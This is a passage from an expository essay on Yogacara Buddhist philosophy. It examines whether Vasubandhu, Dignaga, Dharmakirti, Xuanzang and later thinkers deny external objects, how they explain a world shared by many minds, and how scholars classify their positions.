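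The remaining objections concern morality and other people. The opponent asks why good and bad acts in dreams don't have the same karmic results as acts in waking life, and Vasubandhu answers that sleep dulls the mind. The opponent also asks how teachers can improve their students if nobody has a voice, and how a butcher can kill a sheep if neither has a body. Vasubandhu replies that mind-streams affect one another directly. He points out that his opponents believe demons can make people lose their memory and that the anger of sages once emptied forests. In the same way, the butcher's mental act interrupts the sheep's life, so the butcher is still guilty of killing it.

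Finally, the opponent argues that if mind readers really know another mind, they know something outside their own. Vasubandhu replies that they don't know the other mind as it truly is, but that people don't know their own minds as they truly are either. He doesn't deny that the other mind exists. Hillis, in *An introduction and translation of Vinitadeva's explanation of the first ten verses*, likewise concludes that Vasubandhu rejects external objects, accepts many separate minds, and does not believe in a single absolute mind.

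### What the dream cases prove

Vasubandhu's examples of dreams and ghosts show at most that experiences like ours don't require external objects, not that there are no such objects. Similarly, forged banknotes can look exactly like real ones, so we can't tell that a note is genuine just by looking at it, but it doesn't follow that every note is a forgery.

Some scholars think that Vasubandhu never meant to deny that external objects exist. According to Kellner and Taber, Richard Hayes and Bruce Hall read him as advising us to explain experience from within and to suspend judgement about anything behind it. Claus Oetke argues that even the argument against atoms shows only that we don't experience material bodies, not that none exist, since there might be bodies that nobody ever experiences.

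Oetke is right about the logic, but it is hard to believe that Vasubandhu was suspending judgement. He says at the start that he means to exclude external objects. He also explains how a sheep can die without having a body, which he would not need to do if he had left open whether sheep have bodies. It is harder to explain how he thought he had established that there are no external objects.

Vasubandhu may have intended a reduction to absurdity, with the argument against atoms as the main proof and the rest of the work answering objections. Erich Frauwallner, an Austrian scholar of Indian philosophy, read the text this way. A successful reduction would prove that external objects don't exist, not just that we can explain experience without them. But Kellner and Taber point out that Vasubandhu introduces this argument only to settle how to interpret scripture. If he thought he had proved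 external objects impossible, he would not have needed to show first that experience can be explained without them. The proof also depends on a conception of atoms that physicists no longer hold.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead reads the text as an argument to the best explanation. The dream cases show that mere representation is possible, and Vasubandhu then argues that it explains experience more simply than matter does. If nobody can give a coherent account of matter, or of how it acts on minds, it is better to suppose that minds act on minds directly. This reading fits his argument about the guardians of hell well. But Vasubandhu, like the phenomenalists, must then explain why different views of a table fit together if there is no table. His opponents already believed that karma explained part of this, but a physicalist doesn't.

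Kellner and Taber think that Vasubandhu is giving an argument from ignorance, which concludes that something does not exist because there is no evidence for it. He had already argued this way against the self in the last chapter of his *Commentary on the Treasury of the Abhidharma*, where he claimed that neither perception nor inference reveals a self and that scripture does not teach that one exists. In the *Twenty Verses* he considers inference in verses 1–7, scripture in verses 8–15 and perception in verses 16 and 17. This reading explains the order of the text better than the others, although Kellner and Taber concede that he never states the conclusion himself.

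Arguments from ignorance are good only when we would expect to find evidence if the thing existed. Physicists gave up the ether, the medium in which light waves were supposed to travel, after experiments that should have detected it did not. The later Buddhist philosopher Dharmakirti used the example of a fire burning unseen behind a mountain to show that failing to perceive something remote does not prove that it doesn't exist.

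Vasubandhu's dream cases make this problem worse for him. If our experience could be the same with or without external objects, we should not expect decisive evidence for them even if they exist, so the lack of such evidence gives us no reason to deny them. A realist can also count the order of experience as some evidence for external objects, as in the explanatory objection.

### Dignaga's two conditions

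Dignaga, a Buddhist logician who lived around 500, argued against external objects of perception without first having to prove that atoms are impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Yogācāra* (2024) describes his *Investigation of the Object* as a work of eight verses with a brief commentary. He sets two conditions on the object of a perception: it must cause the perception, and it must appear in it. The argument, which N. Aiyaswami Shastri translates in *Alamban Pariksha*, is roughly this:

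1. Individual atoms may cause a perception, but they don't appear in it, because nobody's experience looks like atoms.
2. A cluster appears in the perception, but it can't cause it, because only real things are causes and a cluster is not a real thing in addition to its atoms.
3. Neither atoms nor clusters therefore meet both conditions.

He compares a cluster to the second moon that a person with defective eyes sees. The second moon appears in the person's experience but does not cause it, since there is no second moon. The defect in the eyes causes the person to see two.

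Some of Dignaga's opponents suggest that each atom has several aspects, including the form of the cluster it belongs to. Dignaga objects that a pot and a cup would then look alike, because their atoms don't differ in shape or size. The opponents answer that the pot and the cup have different forms because their necks, bellies and bases differ. Dignaga replies that these forms don't belong to the atoms, which are the only real things in a pot.

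The best objection to Dignaga's argument is that an arrangement can make a difference without being an extra thing. The same bricks can form a wall or a path, and only the wall stops the wind. Atoms arranged as a pot can jointly cause a perception, and their arrangement appears in it, so together they meet both of his conditions. The arrangement also affects which light reaches the eye, yet Dignaga has to deny that arrangements are real.

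Dignaga himself holds that the object of a perception is an aspect of the perception, such as the blue that appears in it. This aspect clearly meets the condition of appearing in the perception, but it is less clear how it could cause the perception, since the two exist at the same time. He suggests that it counts as a cause because the perception never occurs without it, or because it leaves behind a power that produces a later perception. The Hindu philosopher Kumarila rejects both answers. He argues that two things can always occur together without one causing the other, and that if one blue aspect only helps to produce a later perception, the blue that causes that perception is not the blue that appears in it.

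### Dharmakirti on blue and the awareness of blue

Dharmakirti, who wrote about a century after Dignaga, argued that blue and the awareness of blue are not different because they always occur together. Taber, in *Philosophical Reflections on the sahopalambhaniyama Argument*, examines whether this could prove that nothing exists outside awareness. In its simplest form, the argument is:

1. Whenever someone apprehends blue, they apprehend the awareness of blue, and the reverse.
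2. Things that people always apprehend together are not different.
3. Blue is therefore not different from the awareness of blue.

Taber notes that the argument is interesting only if we leave it open at the start whether blue is inside or outside the mind. If "blue" already means an aspect of awareness, the conclusion is trivial.

Dharmakirti says that the conclusion holds even if there is an external object. He may therefore have wanted to prove only that each perception contains both an awareness and the form it is aware of, which leaves open whether something outside the mind causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Dignaga and Dharmakirti as idealists in their final positions, but notes that they tried hard to make most of their views independent of idealism. Other philosophers, including the Hindu critic Shankara, read the argument as a direct proof that external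 objects don't exist.

Shankara objected that awareness stays the same while its objects change. Seeing a pot and seeing a cloth have different objects but are both cases of awareness, just as a white cow and a black cow differ in colour but are both cows. The English philosopher G. E. Moore made the same point in 1903 about sensations of blue and green. This objection defeats any version of the argument that concerns awareness in general, because we are often aware without being aware of blue. But Dharmakirti can reply that he means the awareness of blue in particular, which does come and go with the blue.

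The second premise is more vulnerable, because light and colour seem to be different things even though we never see a colour without light. Krasser, in *Rngog Lotsaba On Sahopalambhaniyama Proof In Dharmakirtis Pramanaviniscaya*, notes that Dharmakirti answered an objection about light and colour. A defender can say that the two are not always perceived together, because we can see light without seeing any particular surface.

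But a better case against the premise involves two things that we could never experience separately, even if they were different. Nobody can check whether a leaf is still green when no one is aware of it, because checking would make someone aware of it. We would therefore always find the colour and the awareness together, even if the colour could exist without the awareness. Someone can also accept that green as we experience it can't exist without awareness, and still believe that the leaf's surface reflects green light when nobody is looking.

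## How Yogacara explains a world shared by many minds

If no external table causes our experiences of a table, something else must. Yogacara philosophers traced each experience to the past of the mind that has it. In their theory, a person's acts and perceptions leave seeds in the storehouse consciousness, a level of the mind-stream that operates below awareness, and these seeds later ripen into new experiences.

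### How seeds ripen

Asanga, in *The Summary of the Great Vehicle* (an English version of the *Mahāyānasaṃgraha*), compares the process to sesame that takes on the scent of flowers. The flowers wither, but the sesame still smells of them. The cycle has four steps:

1. Someone does or experiences something, such as losing their temper.
2. This plants a seed in their storehouse consciousness at the same moment.
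3. The seed lasts only a moment, but it produces another like it, and so on in an unbroken series.
4. When other conditions are right, the seed produces an experience of its own kind, such as a new burst of anger, which plants a further seed.

The storehouse and the experiences therefore cause each other. Asanga compares them to reeds that stay upright by leaning on one another.

He distinguishes three kinds of seed. Seeds of language produce experiences of bodies, places, times and numbers, so even the space around a river comes from seeds. Seeds of the belief in a self lead people to distinguish themselves from others. A third kind determines whether a being is reborn into a good life or a bad one.

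### The eight consciousnesses

Earlier Buddhists recognised six kinds of consciousness, one for each of the five senses and a sixth that combines what the senses provide and applies concepts to it. Yogacara philosophers added a seventh, called *manas*, and an eighth, the storehouse. Through *manas*, people constantly mistake the storehouse for a lasting self. Li (2019) writes in *Through the Mirror* that the first six come and go, and even the sixth stops in deep sleep or a coma, while the seventh and eighth continue.

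Asanga gives several reasons for believing in a storehouse:

- Habits survive interruptions. Someone looks at a thing with desire, then hears a noise, and later feels the desire again. By then the first visual experience no longer exists, so it can't be what causes the new desire. A trace must have survived somewhere, and it can't have been in the hearing, which had nothing to do with the desire.
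- People return from unconscious states. Buddhists believed that advanced meditators could stop all thought for a time. The Buddha taught that consciousness does not leave the body in this state, so some consciousness other than the usual six must remain.
- Something has to keep the sense organs alive, and no single sense can do this because each depends on its own organ and is often inactive.
- Something has to connect one life with the next. In 84000's *Unraveling the Intent*, a translation of an early Yogacara scripture, the Buddha describes a mind containing all the seeds that merges with the embryo and grows.

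Asanga believed that, at death, the bodies of good people grow cold from the head down and those of bad people from the feet up, and he argued that only a storehouse consciousness could explain the difference.

Readers who reject rebirth can still accept the argument from habits, but they don't need a storehouse to explain habits. Brains keep traces of experience during sleep, and brain damage can destroy those traces. Asanga considers a similar proposal, that body and mind together carry the seeds. He objects that some gods exist for a time without any consciousness, and that on this proposal they could never become conscious again. This objection is unlikely to persuade a physicalist. But someone who denies that matter exists can't appeal to brains, and can instead use the storehouse to explain most of what a physicalist explains with brains.

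### Common seeds and the light of many lamps

Seeds explain how one person's past affects that person's future, but not why two people see the same mountain. Asanga therefore holds that the storehouse has a common aspect, which is the seed of the physical world, including mountains and rivers, and an individual aspect, which is the seed of each being's own sensations.

Each mind-stream has its own seeds. Seeds in different mind-streams are called common because they produce similar results, not because several people share a single seed. Beings who acted in similar ways in the past now experience similar surroundings. No god has to arrange this, and Asanga lists belief in a creator among the errors of people who don't understand the storehouse. He compares these people to blind men who each touch part of an elephant and take it for a plough handle or a broom.

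The storehouse consciousness also perceives. Waldron (2023), in *Alayavijnana as Keystone Dharma*, translates an early account in which it always perceives two objects, an inner basis and an "external, shared world". On this account, a sleeper's mind-stream would keep presenting the bedroom, though the sleeper isn't aware of it.

The Chinese monk Xuanzang (c. 602–664) developed this account in the *Cheng weishi lun*, a commentary on Vasubandhu's *Thirty Verses* that he compiled from Indian materials. He says that each being's storehouse produces its own image of the world, but that the images are alike and occupy the same place. He compares them to the lights of several lamps in one room, which each fill the whole room and look like a single light. *What is shared by bodhisattvas and their target audience?* (Li 2025) discusses a comment by Xuanzang's student Kuiji, who points out that if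 the light really were one thing, removing a lamp would leave light that no longer filled the room. Each lamp has its own light, so the others still fill the room, and in the same way the world can remain when one being leaves it. Asanga similarly thinks that when someone attains awakening, the world they shared with others does not disappear, because other minds still support it.

Xuanzang also asks whose minds produce the world we live in, and Kuiji explains the three answers he considers:

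- All beings produce it together. But buddhas have purified their minds, so they could not produce a world like ours out of ignorance.
- Only the beings who live here now, or will be born here, produce it. But a world that is about to end may have no present or future inhabitants, and nothing would then support it until it collapsed.
- All beings whose minds suit them to such a world produce it, wherever in the universe they are. Xuanzang and Kuiji accept this answer.

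The lamp comparison explains how many sources can produce what looks like one result, but the lights overlap because the lamps stand in the same room, which exists whether or not anyone lights the lamps. The Yogacara philosophers deny that any such space exists outside minds, so they still have to explain what makes it true that two images of a mountain are in the same place.

Yogacara explains the shared world partly by common seeds and partly by direct influence between minds, which Vasubandhu also used to explain how a butcher kills a sheep. In verse 18 of the *Twenty Verses*, he makes this influence a general principle, which Silk translates as "all beings exert an influence on each others' manifestations". When a teacher speaks, an event in the teacher's mind-stream causes an experience of hearing in the student's, and no sound travels between them.

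### Two people and a trout

Suppose two people stand on a footbridge over a river while a trout swims below. According to Yogacara, no river exists outside the mind-streams of the two people and the trout. Each person's storehouse consciousness presents a river, and their visual experience depends on it. Both people see brown water moving to the left because both have the seeds of a human life.

Asanga holds that every kind of living being has a storehouse, so the trout has one too. Its past acts led to life as a fish, and in some later versions of the river example, fish see the water as their home. This fits Sonam Kachru's reading of Vasubandhu, on which having experiences of a world means being the kind of being that suits an environment its own actions helped to make. Kachru gives this reading in Columbia University Press' *Of Understanding Experience and the Experience of Understanding*,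 where he writes about his book on the *Twenty Verses*.

One of the people now drops a stone. About a second later, both people see a splash and the trout darts away. Common seeds can explain why a river appears in all three mind-streams, but not why a splash occurs at that moment, since the person could have kept the stone. The principle in verse 18 is more useful here, because the decision to drop the stone occurs in one mind-stream and changes what happens in the other two.

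Similarly, two computers that run the same program from the same starting number can generate identical landscapes without communicating. But when a player on one computer cuts down a tree, that computer has to send the other a message. Common seeds are like the shared starting number, and direct influence is like the message.

But the three views of the river are not all alike. The trout sees everything above a calm surface squeezed into a circle about 97 degrees across, because light bends at the surface. This bending also makes the trout appear at about three quarters of its real depth to someone looking straight down. Anyone who knows the position of the surface and the law of refraction can work out both views. Similar seeds would explain similar experiences, but here the Yogacara philosopher has to explain why different experiences fit a single arrangement of bridge, surface and fish.

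### Tzohar on the hungry ghosts

The river that hungry ghosts see as pus became a standard example in Buddhist philosophy. *Nectar, Water, or Blood?*, an Oxford thesis, traces the history of a version in which gods see nectar, humans see water, and ghosts see blood. Vasubandhu used the ghosts to show that observers can agree without an external object. In *Imagine Being a Preta* (*preta* is Sanskrit for "hungry ghost"), Roy Tzohar (2017) reads Vasubandhu, Asanga and the later commentator Sthiramati as making a stronger claim, that agreement is incompatible with objects that exist independently of minds.

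Yogacara attributes agreement between observers to their karma, not to the nature of an independent thing. Humans agree that a river is water, while ghosts agree that it is pus. If agreement proved that the water was really there, as a realist says, it would also prove that the pus was, but the river can't be both. The two groups see different things because their past acts differ. Tzohar concludes that Yogacara thinkers radically revised the distinction between shared and private experience. For them, a river is shared in that similar experiences occur in several mind-streams, though each of those experiences is also private.

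This is a good account of what sharing could mean without external objects, but the example doesn't rule such objects out. A realist can say that the ghosts are wrong, or that what something is like depends partly on who perceives it. The same bowl of lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. The river example also assumes that gods, humans and ghosts all find a river in the same place. Their karma is very different, so similar karma can't easily explain this agreement.

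### Whether there are other minds

Yogacara philosophers need other minds to explain the shared world, but their theory makes it harder to show that there are any. Xuanzang returns to the objection that mind readers would have to know something outside their own minds.

Xuanzang holds that we know other minds only through images that arise in our own. He compares consciousness to a mirror in which something outside seems to appear, rather than to a hand that grasps a thing or the sun that lights it up. Schmithausen (2005), in *On the Problem of the External World*, argues from this and other passages that Xuanzang accepted many real mind-streams and denied that any matter exists outside all of them. Schmithausen was replying to Dan Lusthaus, who thinks Xuanzang allowed matter to exist independently, just as other people's minds do. Correctly translated, one of the sentences Lusthaus relies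 on instead means that we also know visible things only through images.

The mirror comparison explains how we could know another mind if there is one. Dharmakirti tried to prove that there are others in a short work called *Proof of Other Mind-Streams*, on which Silk thinks the *Twenty Verses* probably had an influence. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. When I speak or move on purpose, an intention in my mind comes before the appearance of speech or movement.
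2. Similar appearances occur when I have no such intention, as when someone asks me a question.
3. Appearances of the same kind have the same kind of cause.
4. An intention outside my mind-stream must therefore cause them.
5. There is therefore at least one other mind-stream.

Dharmakirti's realist opponents infer other minds from what bodies do, and they think an idealist cannot make this inference. He replies that realists also start from how speech and movement appear to them, so the inference is no weaker if there are no bodies. When they object that people in dreams speak too, he answers that other minds cause dream speech indirectly, through traces left by earlier encounters.

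This reply works against the realist but creates a problem for Yogacara itself. If my own seeds can make me perceive a river that isn't there, they might also make me perceive a friend who isn't there. I would not have intended the friend's words, but they could still come from my storehouse, whose contents I can't inspect. Schwitzgebel and Moore faced the same problem when they conceded that Schwitzgebel's opponent at chess might have been his own unconscious mind.

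In *Refutation of Other Mind-Streams*, the eleventh-century Buddhist philosopher Ratnakirti attacked Dharmakirti's inference. We know that fire causes smoke because we have seen smoke appear with fire and not without it. To establish that intentions cause speech, we would have to observe intentions in the same way, but each of us can observe only our own. The rule that my intentions cause speech does not apply to speech I did not intend, and nobody has ever been able to check a rule that covers everyone's intentions.

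He then argues that, ultimately, there are no other mind-streams:

1. If another mind were really distinct from mine, being distinct from it would be part of what my mind is.
2. A mind is aware of what it is.
3. I would therefore be aware of my mind as distinct from the other one.
4. To be aware of this, I would have to be aware of both minds.
5. I am aware only of my own.
6. My mind is therefore not really distinct from any other.

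Ratnakirti denied other minds only at the level of ultimate truth. He accepted them as part of ordinary truth, so people could still talk about one another.

His first argument is the better one, but its standard of evidence is too strict. Nobody has watched hydrogen fuse in the core of the sun, but physicists have good reason to believe it does because fusion explains the sun's heat and the neutrinos that reach the Earth. Similarly, other minds can be a good explanation of speech even if nobody observes them directly. The second argument fails because a relation can hold without anyone being aware of it. A woman may be taller than a stranger she has never heard of, even though she can't tell this from her own experience.

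### Resistance, persistence and regularity

Yogacara explains resistance to our will better than it explains the other three facts that the explanatory objection appeals to. The seeds that ripen today come from acts people can no longer change, and they ripen in a part of the mind people can't see into. Someone who wants to draw the queen of clubs may therefore draw the ten of diamonds, just as someone who wants to stay calm may lose their temper.

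The theory can also account for things that nobody consciously perceives. Russell's cat is easy to explain, because it has its own mind-stream in which hunger can grow while it is out of sight. A table in a locked room has no mind-stream, but if the storehouse always presents the surrounding world, the table can persist in many storehouses while everyone sleeps. On Kuiji's account, minds elsewhere support even an uninhabited world. The storehouse resembles the computer that keeps a description of a room when no player is in it, except that every player has their own copy. But the storehouse must then hold an enormous amount of detail, and Asanga gives no independent evidence that it does.

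The regularity of nature is harder to explain. Asanga requires each seed to have a fixed character, so anger produces more anger. This accounts for habits, but someone who has never seen ice can still leave water outside on a cold night and find it frozen in the morning. The water also freezes at the same temperature for them as for everyone else. A Yogacara philosopher can say that this person acquired the right seeds in an earlier life, but the same answer would fit if water froze at 30°C, so it doesn't explain why water freezes at 0°C.

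### Whether similar karma explains agreement

Agreement between observers is the hardest fact for Yogacara to explain. In its account, two people see the same river because they have similar karma, but the evidence that their karma is similar is that they see the same river. The account seems only to rename the agreement, like a doctor's explanation that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

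Even if karma is real, countless mind-streams must stay coordinated from one moment to the next, so initial similarity is not enough. In *I Take Refuge in the Sangha. But how?*, Jay Garfield (2019) replies to Tzohar, Kachru and Catherine Prueitt that nobody has yet explained genuine intersubjectivity, as opposed to parallel subjectivity. Two people who dream of the same river on the same night have parallel experiences without meeting each other. Buddhists were still debating the question long after Xuanzang. In *What is Our Shared Sensory World?*, Ernest Brewster (2018) describes a dispute in Ming dynasty China between the Yogacara scholar Zhengui and his critic Zhencheng about how minds could share a world on Yogacara premises.

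A defender of Yogacara can say that agreement is part of what it means to live in the same world, so beings whose experiences did not fit ours would not count as living in our world. This makes the agreement less mysterious, but it requires a great many mind-streams. If the possible worlds differed in only 100 independent yes-or-no features, and each stream had these features at random, there would have to be about 10<sup>30</sup> other streams for one, on average, to match a given stream. Buddhists believe in countless beings, but even if two streams matched today, that would give no reason to expect them to match tomorrow.

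A better reply is that the features are not random, because the streams have a common history. Li emphasises that beings create common seeds by acting together over many lives. In the same way, people who grow up together often have similar accents because they have listened to one another for years. For Buddhists, this history has no beginning, so there was never a first moment when unconnected minds happened to match.

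This reply relies on the direct influence between minds that Vasubandhu describes in verse 18, which gives Yogacara an advantage over Leibniz, who needed God to make the monads match. But the influence has to follow very specific rules. When the stone falls, the influence must produce one view of the splash for the person who dropped it, another for their companion, a third for the trout, and none for someone in the next valley. We would normally explain these differences by distance and direction, but on the Yogacara view there is no space between minds. Events that no one intends are also hard to explain. When lightning strikes a tree, everyone nearby sees the flash at once, and it is not clear which mind influenced the others.

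Perhaps storehouses constantly influence one another below awareness, according to laws that match those of optics and mechanics. This would explain why observers agree, and a Yogacara philosopher could match a physicalist's predictions of what each observer will see. But all the predictions would come from treating the mind-streams as if they had positions around a single river. A Yogacara philosopher who accepted such laws would be accepting something very close to a physical world, made up of relations among minds, and would have to explain why these relations have the structure of three-dimensional space.

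## Whether Yogacara holds that mind is ultimately real

The *Treatise on the Three Natures*, a 38-verse poem that Buddhist tradition attributes to Vasubandhu, teaches that people who see that everything is only mind stop perceiving objects, and then stop perceiving mind as well. Yet it seems that at least the mind-streams must be real if they produce the shared world. Scholars disagree about whether a philosophy that ends with people no longer perceiving mind is idealism. The answer depends largely on what is ultimately real, which for Buddhists means real apart from the ways people talk and think, as opposed to conventionally real, which means real only within ordinary talk and thought.

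### The conjured elephant

The poem describes a roadside magic show. A magician recites a spell over a piece of wood, and the audience sees an elephant. Vasubandhu, if he wrote the poem, uses the show to explain three natures that everything has:

- The imagined nature is how a thing seems to be. In the show, this is the elephant that the audience thinks is there.
- The dependent nature is the process that produces the seeming. In the show, this is the audience's visual experience, which occurs because of the spell.
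- The perfected nature is the absence of the first in the second. In the show, this is the fact that the experience contains no elephant.

The three natures are three ways of describing one event. Garfield (2002), in *Vasubandhu’s Treatise on the Three Natures*, compares this to the "water" that drivers see on a hot road, where there is a mirage but no water.

The spell stands for the storehouse consciousness. Verse 30 compares the elephant to duality, the division of experience into someone who perceives and something they perceive, such as a tree. Both sides of this division are imaginary. Jonathan Gold, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Vasubandhu, compares this to a virtual reality game. The software generates both the castle each player sees and the place they see it from, and both are unreal.

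The poem therefore rejects the subject along with the object. Garfield explains that the mind we find through introspection is also an object of experience, so if such objects are unreal, that mind is unreal too.

An idealist can still call the dependent nature mental, since it is a flow of experience, though one without a subject or an object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Yogacara, the standard reading is that this flow is ultimately real but can't be described in words. Later Yogacara philosophers disagreed about what it contains. Paramartha, a sixth-century translator of Yogacara works into Chinese, taught that a pure ninth consciousness arises when the ordinary kinds cease. In the eleventh century, Jnanashrimitra held that the forms in awareness, such as a patch of blue, really exist, while Ratnakarashanti denied this.

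The awareness Ratnakarashanti describes has no subject, no object and no colours or shapes. It is hard to say why it counts as mental, because we usually identify an experience by who has it or what it is like.

### What the piece of wood stands for

Verse 30 also compares reality to the piece of wood, and scholars disagree about what this means. In his 2002 commentary, Garfield takes "reality" to mean the dependent nature, which makes the poem idealist. In *I Am a Brain in a Vat* (2014), he points out that the wood in the story is material and lies outside the minds of the audience. He now reads the poem as denying only that reality divides into subject and object, and as leaving open what else there is. Gold thinks the wood stands for "suchness", a reality that only enlightened beings know and nobody can put into words.

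Verse 33 counts against Garfield's first reading. When the audience sees through the trick, their experience of the elephant vanishes and they see the wood. The wood remains, so it can't stand for that experience. But the next verse, in which nondual awareness arises when duality vanishes, is hard to reconcile with his second reading. This awareness corresponds to seeing the wood, and if it really is nondual, it can't be awareness of a separate thing. Gold's reading fits both verses best, although it relies on a reality about which he can say almost nothing.

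The poem also may not reflect what Vasubandhu thought. Chaturvedi (2023), in *Is the Mind a Magic Trick?*, agrees with Matthew Kapstein that the Vasubandhu who wrote the *Thirty Verses* probably did not write the poem.

### Idealism, phenomenology or neither

Hillis, Kellner and Taber, and Schmithausen defend the traditional reading, on which many minds exist but matter does not. Schmithausen stresses that this reading predates modern scholarship. Medieval Indian and Tibetan authors understood Yogacara this way, including Buddhist critics and Hindu critics such as Shankara.

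Dan Lusthaus argues instead that Yogacara is a kind of phenomenology, which describes experience without making claims about what exists beyond it. On his view, Yogacara philosophers wanted to cure people of attachment, not to offer a better theory of reality. Schmithausen agrees that they had this aim, but he points out that Xuanzang was also a great scholar of Abhidharma, the older Buddhist analysis of what exists, and that the *Cheng weishi lun* partly restates this analysis in terms of mind alone. A philosopher may teach a theory of reality only to cure people of attachment and still believe that the theory is true.

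Their dispute over Xuanzang's sentence about other minds and visible things is also about method. Schmithausen supports his translation with a Tibetan version of a commentary by Wonch'uk, Xuanzang's Korean student. Even in this translation, the sentence leaves open what visible things are apart from our images of them. The Belgian translator Louis de La Vallée Poussin took them to be images in other consciousnesses, and Lusthaus objected that he was reading idealism into the text. Schmithausen thinks clearer statements elsewhere in the same work should settle the question, with early commentaries as supporting evidence. This is a better method than basing a new interpretation of a long work on one short sentence.

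Kellner and Taber find Lusthaus's position confusing. He writes that Yogacara philosophers accept that chairs and trees exist but say that they appear only in consciousness. Kellner and Taber would ordinarily call that idealism.

In *Mere Perception in Vasubandhu's Twenty Verses*, Waldron argues that Vasubandhu was asking how illusions arise, not what truly exists. He thinks that Buddhists from Dignaga onwards made existence the main question and then interpreted earlier texts as if they had asked it too. His best evidence is Vasubandhu's commentary on verse 10, which says that mere representation is itself only a representation. Waldron concludes that mere representation is not a foundation for everything else.

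This is good evidence that Vasubandhu did not regard mind, as we conceive of it, as ultimately real, but not that he left external objects undecided. When he explains how illusions arise, he appeals to seeds and other minds, even in the case of the butcher and the sheep. Waldron takes background from other Yogacara texts, including an account in which the storehouse consciousness depends on material sense organs. But the earliest Yogacara works mostly assume that matter exists, so they can't show that Vasubandhu still thought it might.

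Ethan Mills reads Vasubandhu as an epistemological phenomenalist, for whom we can know only appearances. This brings Vasubandhu close to scepticism about the external world. Kellner and Taber, who read the *Twenty Verses* as an argument from ignorance, reply to all such readings that Vasubandhu may have expected his readers to conclude for themselves that matter does not exist, once he had shown that we can explain experience without it.

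Gold combines parts of both views by separating three levels. What we experience is mental, and so are the causes of our experience, but ultimate reality is neither mental nor physical in any sense we can express. Gold therefore reads Vasubandhu as an idealist about everything that words can describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia's 2024 article on Yogacara uses similar levels and treats only the third as seriously in doubt. Gold's account explains both the butcher and the commentary on verse 10, which is hard to do on the other readings.

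### Whether experience is also an illusion

Chaturvedi goes further and asks whether Vasubandhu and his sixth-century commentator Sthiramati were illusionists, who believe that consciousness only seems to exist. Modern illusionists think the brain mistakenly takes its own states to have a felt quality. Garfield had already found illusionism in the *Treatise on the Three Natures*. Chaturvedi looks for it in works more securely attributed to Vasubandhu, including the *Thirty Verses*.

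According to Chaturvedi, Vasubandhu and Sthiramati understand the mind as "the imagination of what is non-existent". Under the influence of inner speech, the mind picks things out, classifies them and fixes on them. This produces the appearance of both a tree and an inner state that represents it. Sthiramati thinks both are illusory, because no state of awareness can really represent a thing by appearing as that thing.

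Chaturvedi considers three kinds of experience that might still be real: the appearances themselves, feelings such as pleasure and pain, and a "luminosity" that Yogacara texts attribute to the mind. He thinks an illusionist can plausibly explain all three away, especially if every experience has to represent something. Pain is the hardest case because it doesn't always seem to represent anything.

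If Chaturvedi is right, all that remains is a process that produces false appearances without any real experience. Modern illusionists can say that this process is physical, but Yogacara philosophers can't. They would also have little reason to call it mental, except that it does some of what we expect a mind to do.

### The Madhyamaka objection

Madhyamaka, the other major school of Mahayana philosophy in India, goes back to Nagarjuna, who lived around 150–250. Its followers hold that everything is empty, which means that nothing has a nature independently of other things. They think Yogacara philosophers were right to give up external objects as ultimate realities but wrong to keep the dependent nature. Candrakirti, whose argument Garfield sets out in his 2014 paper, turned their reasoning against them:

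1. External objects are not ultimately real, because they depend on other things, do not last and have no nature of their own.
2. A mind also depends on countless causes and does not last.
3. It consists of many functions, and only our way of representing them makes them one mind over time.
4. The reasons for denying that objects are ultimately real therefore apply equally to minds.

Candrakirti also rejected the scriptural evidence for idealism. A well-known passage in the *Ten Stages Scripture* teaches that the three realms are only mind. Schmithausen reports that Candrakirti read this as denying that a permanent self makes the world, and as giving mind a larger role than matter in forming the world. On Candrakirti's reading, the passage does not deny that matter exists.

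Yogacara philosophers replied that an illusion needs a basis. There may be no elephant, but the audience must be having some experience, or nothing would seem to be an elephant. They accused Madhyamaka of nihilism and described their own view as a middle way between believing in independent things and believing in nothing.

The reply shows that something must happen for an illusion to occur, but not that what happens is ultimately real. A wave depends on water and water on molecules, but this dependence doesn't prove that the series ends somewhere. A Madhyamaka philosopher can accept as a conventional truth that experiences occur, but deny that they are the foundation of everything else.

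A Yogacara philosopher has a better answer to the first step of Candrakirti's argument, which is that the elephant is unreal because nothing there matches how it appears, not because it depends on a spell. The experience also depends on the spell, but it does occur. Both schools accept that mind has causes, and the *Thirty Verses* describes the dependent nature as "natureless" for this reason. They disagree about whether something with causes can be ultimately real. The Yogacara answer defends the reality of experience against Candrakirti's argument, but it does not defend the reality of a lasting mind that has the experience.

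In the eighth century, Shantarakshita and Kamalashila treated mind-only as a step towards Madhyamaka. They held that it frees people from believing in external objects, and that people can then stop believing in mind as well. Chaturvedi finds a similar sequence in Vasubandhu and Sthiramati, who advised people to drop the belief that only consciousness exists once they no longer needed it, because they could become attached to it. This advice doesn't imply that the belief is false, since people can become attached to true beliefs too.

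### Which label fits which text

No single label fits every Yogacara text.

| Text | Best label | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Stages of Yogic Practice*, an early compilation | Mostly realism about matter | It largely keeps the older Buddhist account of physical things. |
| *Unraveling the Intent* | Disputed | It extends mind-only from objects of meditation to ordinary objects, but Garfield thinks its dependent nature has non-mental causes. |
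| *Twenty Verses* | Idealism with many minds, about whatever words can describe | It explains killing without bodies, but treats mere representation as a construction. |
| *Thirty Verses* | Idealism or illusionism | It traces appearances to mind, but mind may itself be part of the illusion. |
| *Treatise on the Three Natures* | A position beyond subject and object | Mind disappears along with its objects. |
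| Dignaga's *Investigation of the Object* | Idealism about what we perceive | Its arguments allow that atoms may exist unperceived. |
| *Cheng weishi lun* | Idealism with many minds | It accepts other mind-streams but no matter outside all of them. |

### What each reading does to the explanatory objection

The explanatory objection is strongest against idealism with many minds, which must explain why separate mind-streams agree without a physical world to connect them. Vasubandhu left matter out of his account of the guardians of hell because that was simpler, so a critic can also ask why he did not simplify further and accept only his own mind.

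If Yogacara leaves open whether external things exist, as Lusthaus, Waldron and Mills think, it doesn't have to explain the agreement between people's experiences without them. An unknown external cause might account for that agreement, much as Kant's unknown source might. But the theory of seeds would then be at most part of the explanation, and a realist could still argue that a shared physical world best explains the rest.

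Ultimate reality as Gold understands it can't explain why one person sees the front of a tree while another sees the back, because it would need a structure we could describe, and Gold holds that it is beyond description. The seeds and the influence of minds on one another must still explain, at the conventional level, why people's experiences agree. Illusionists also have to explain why different people's illusions match.

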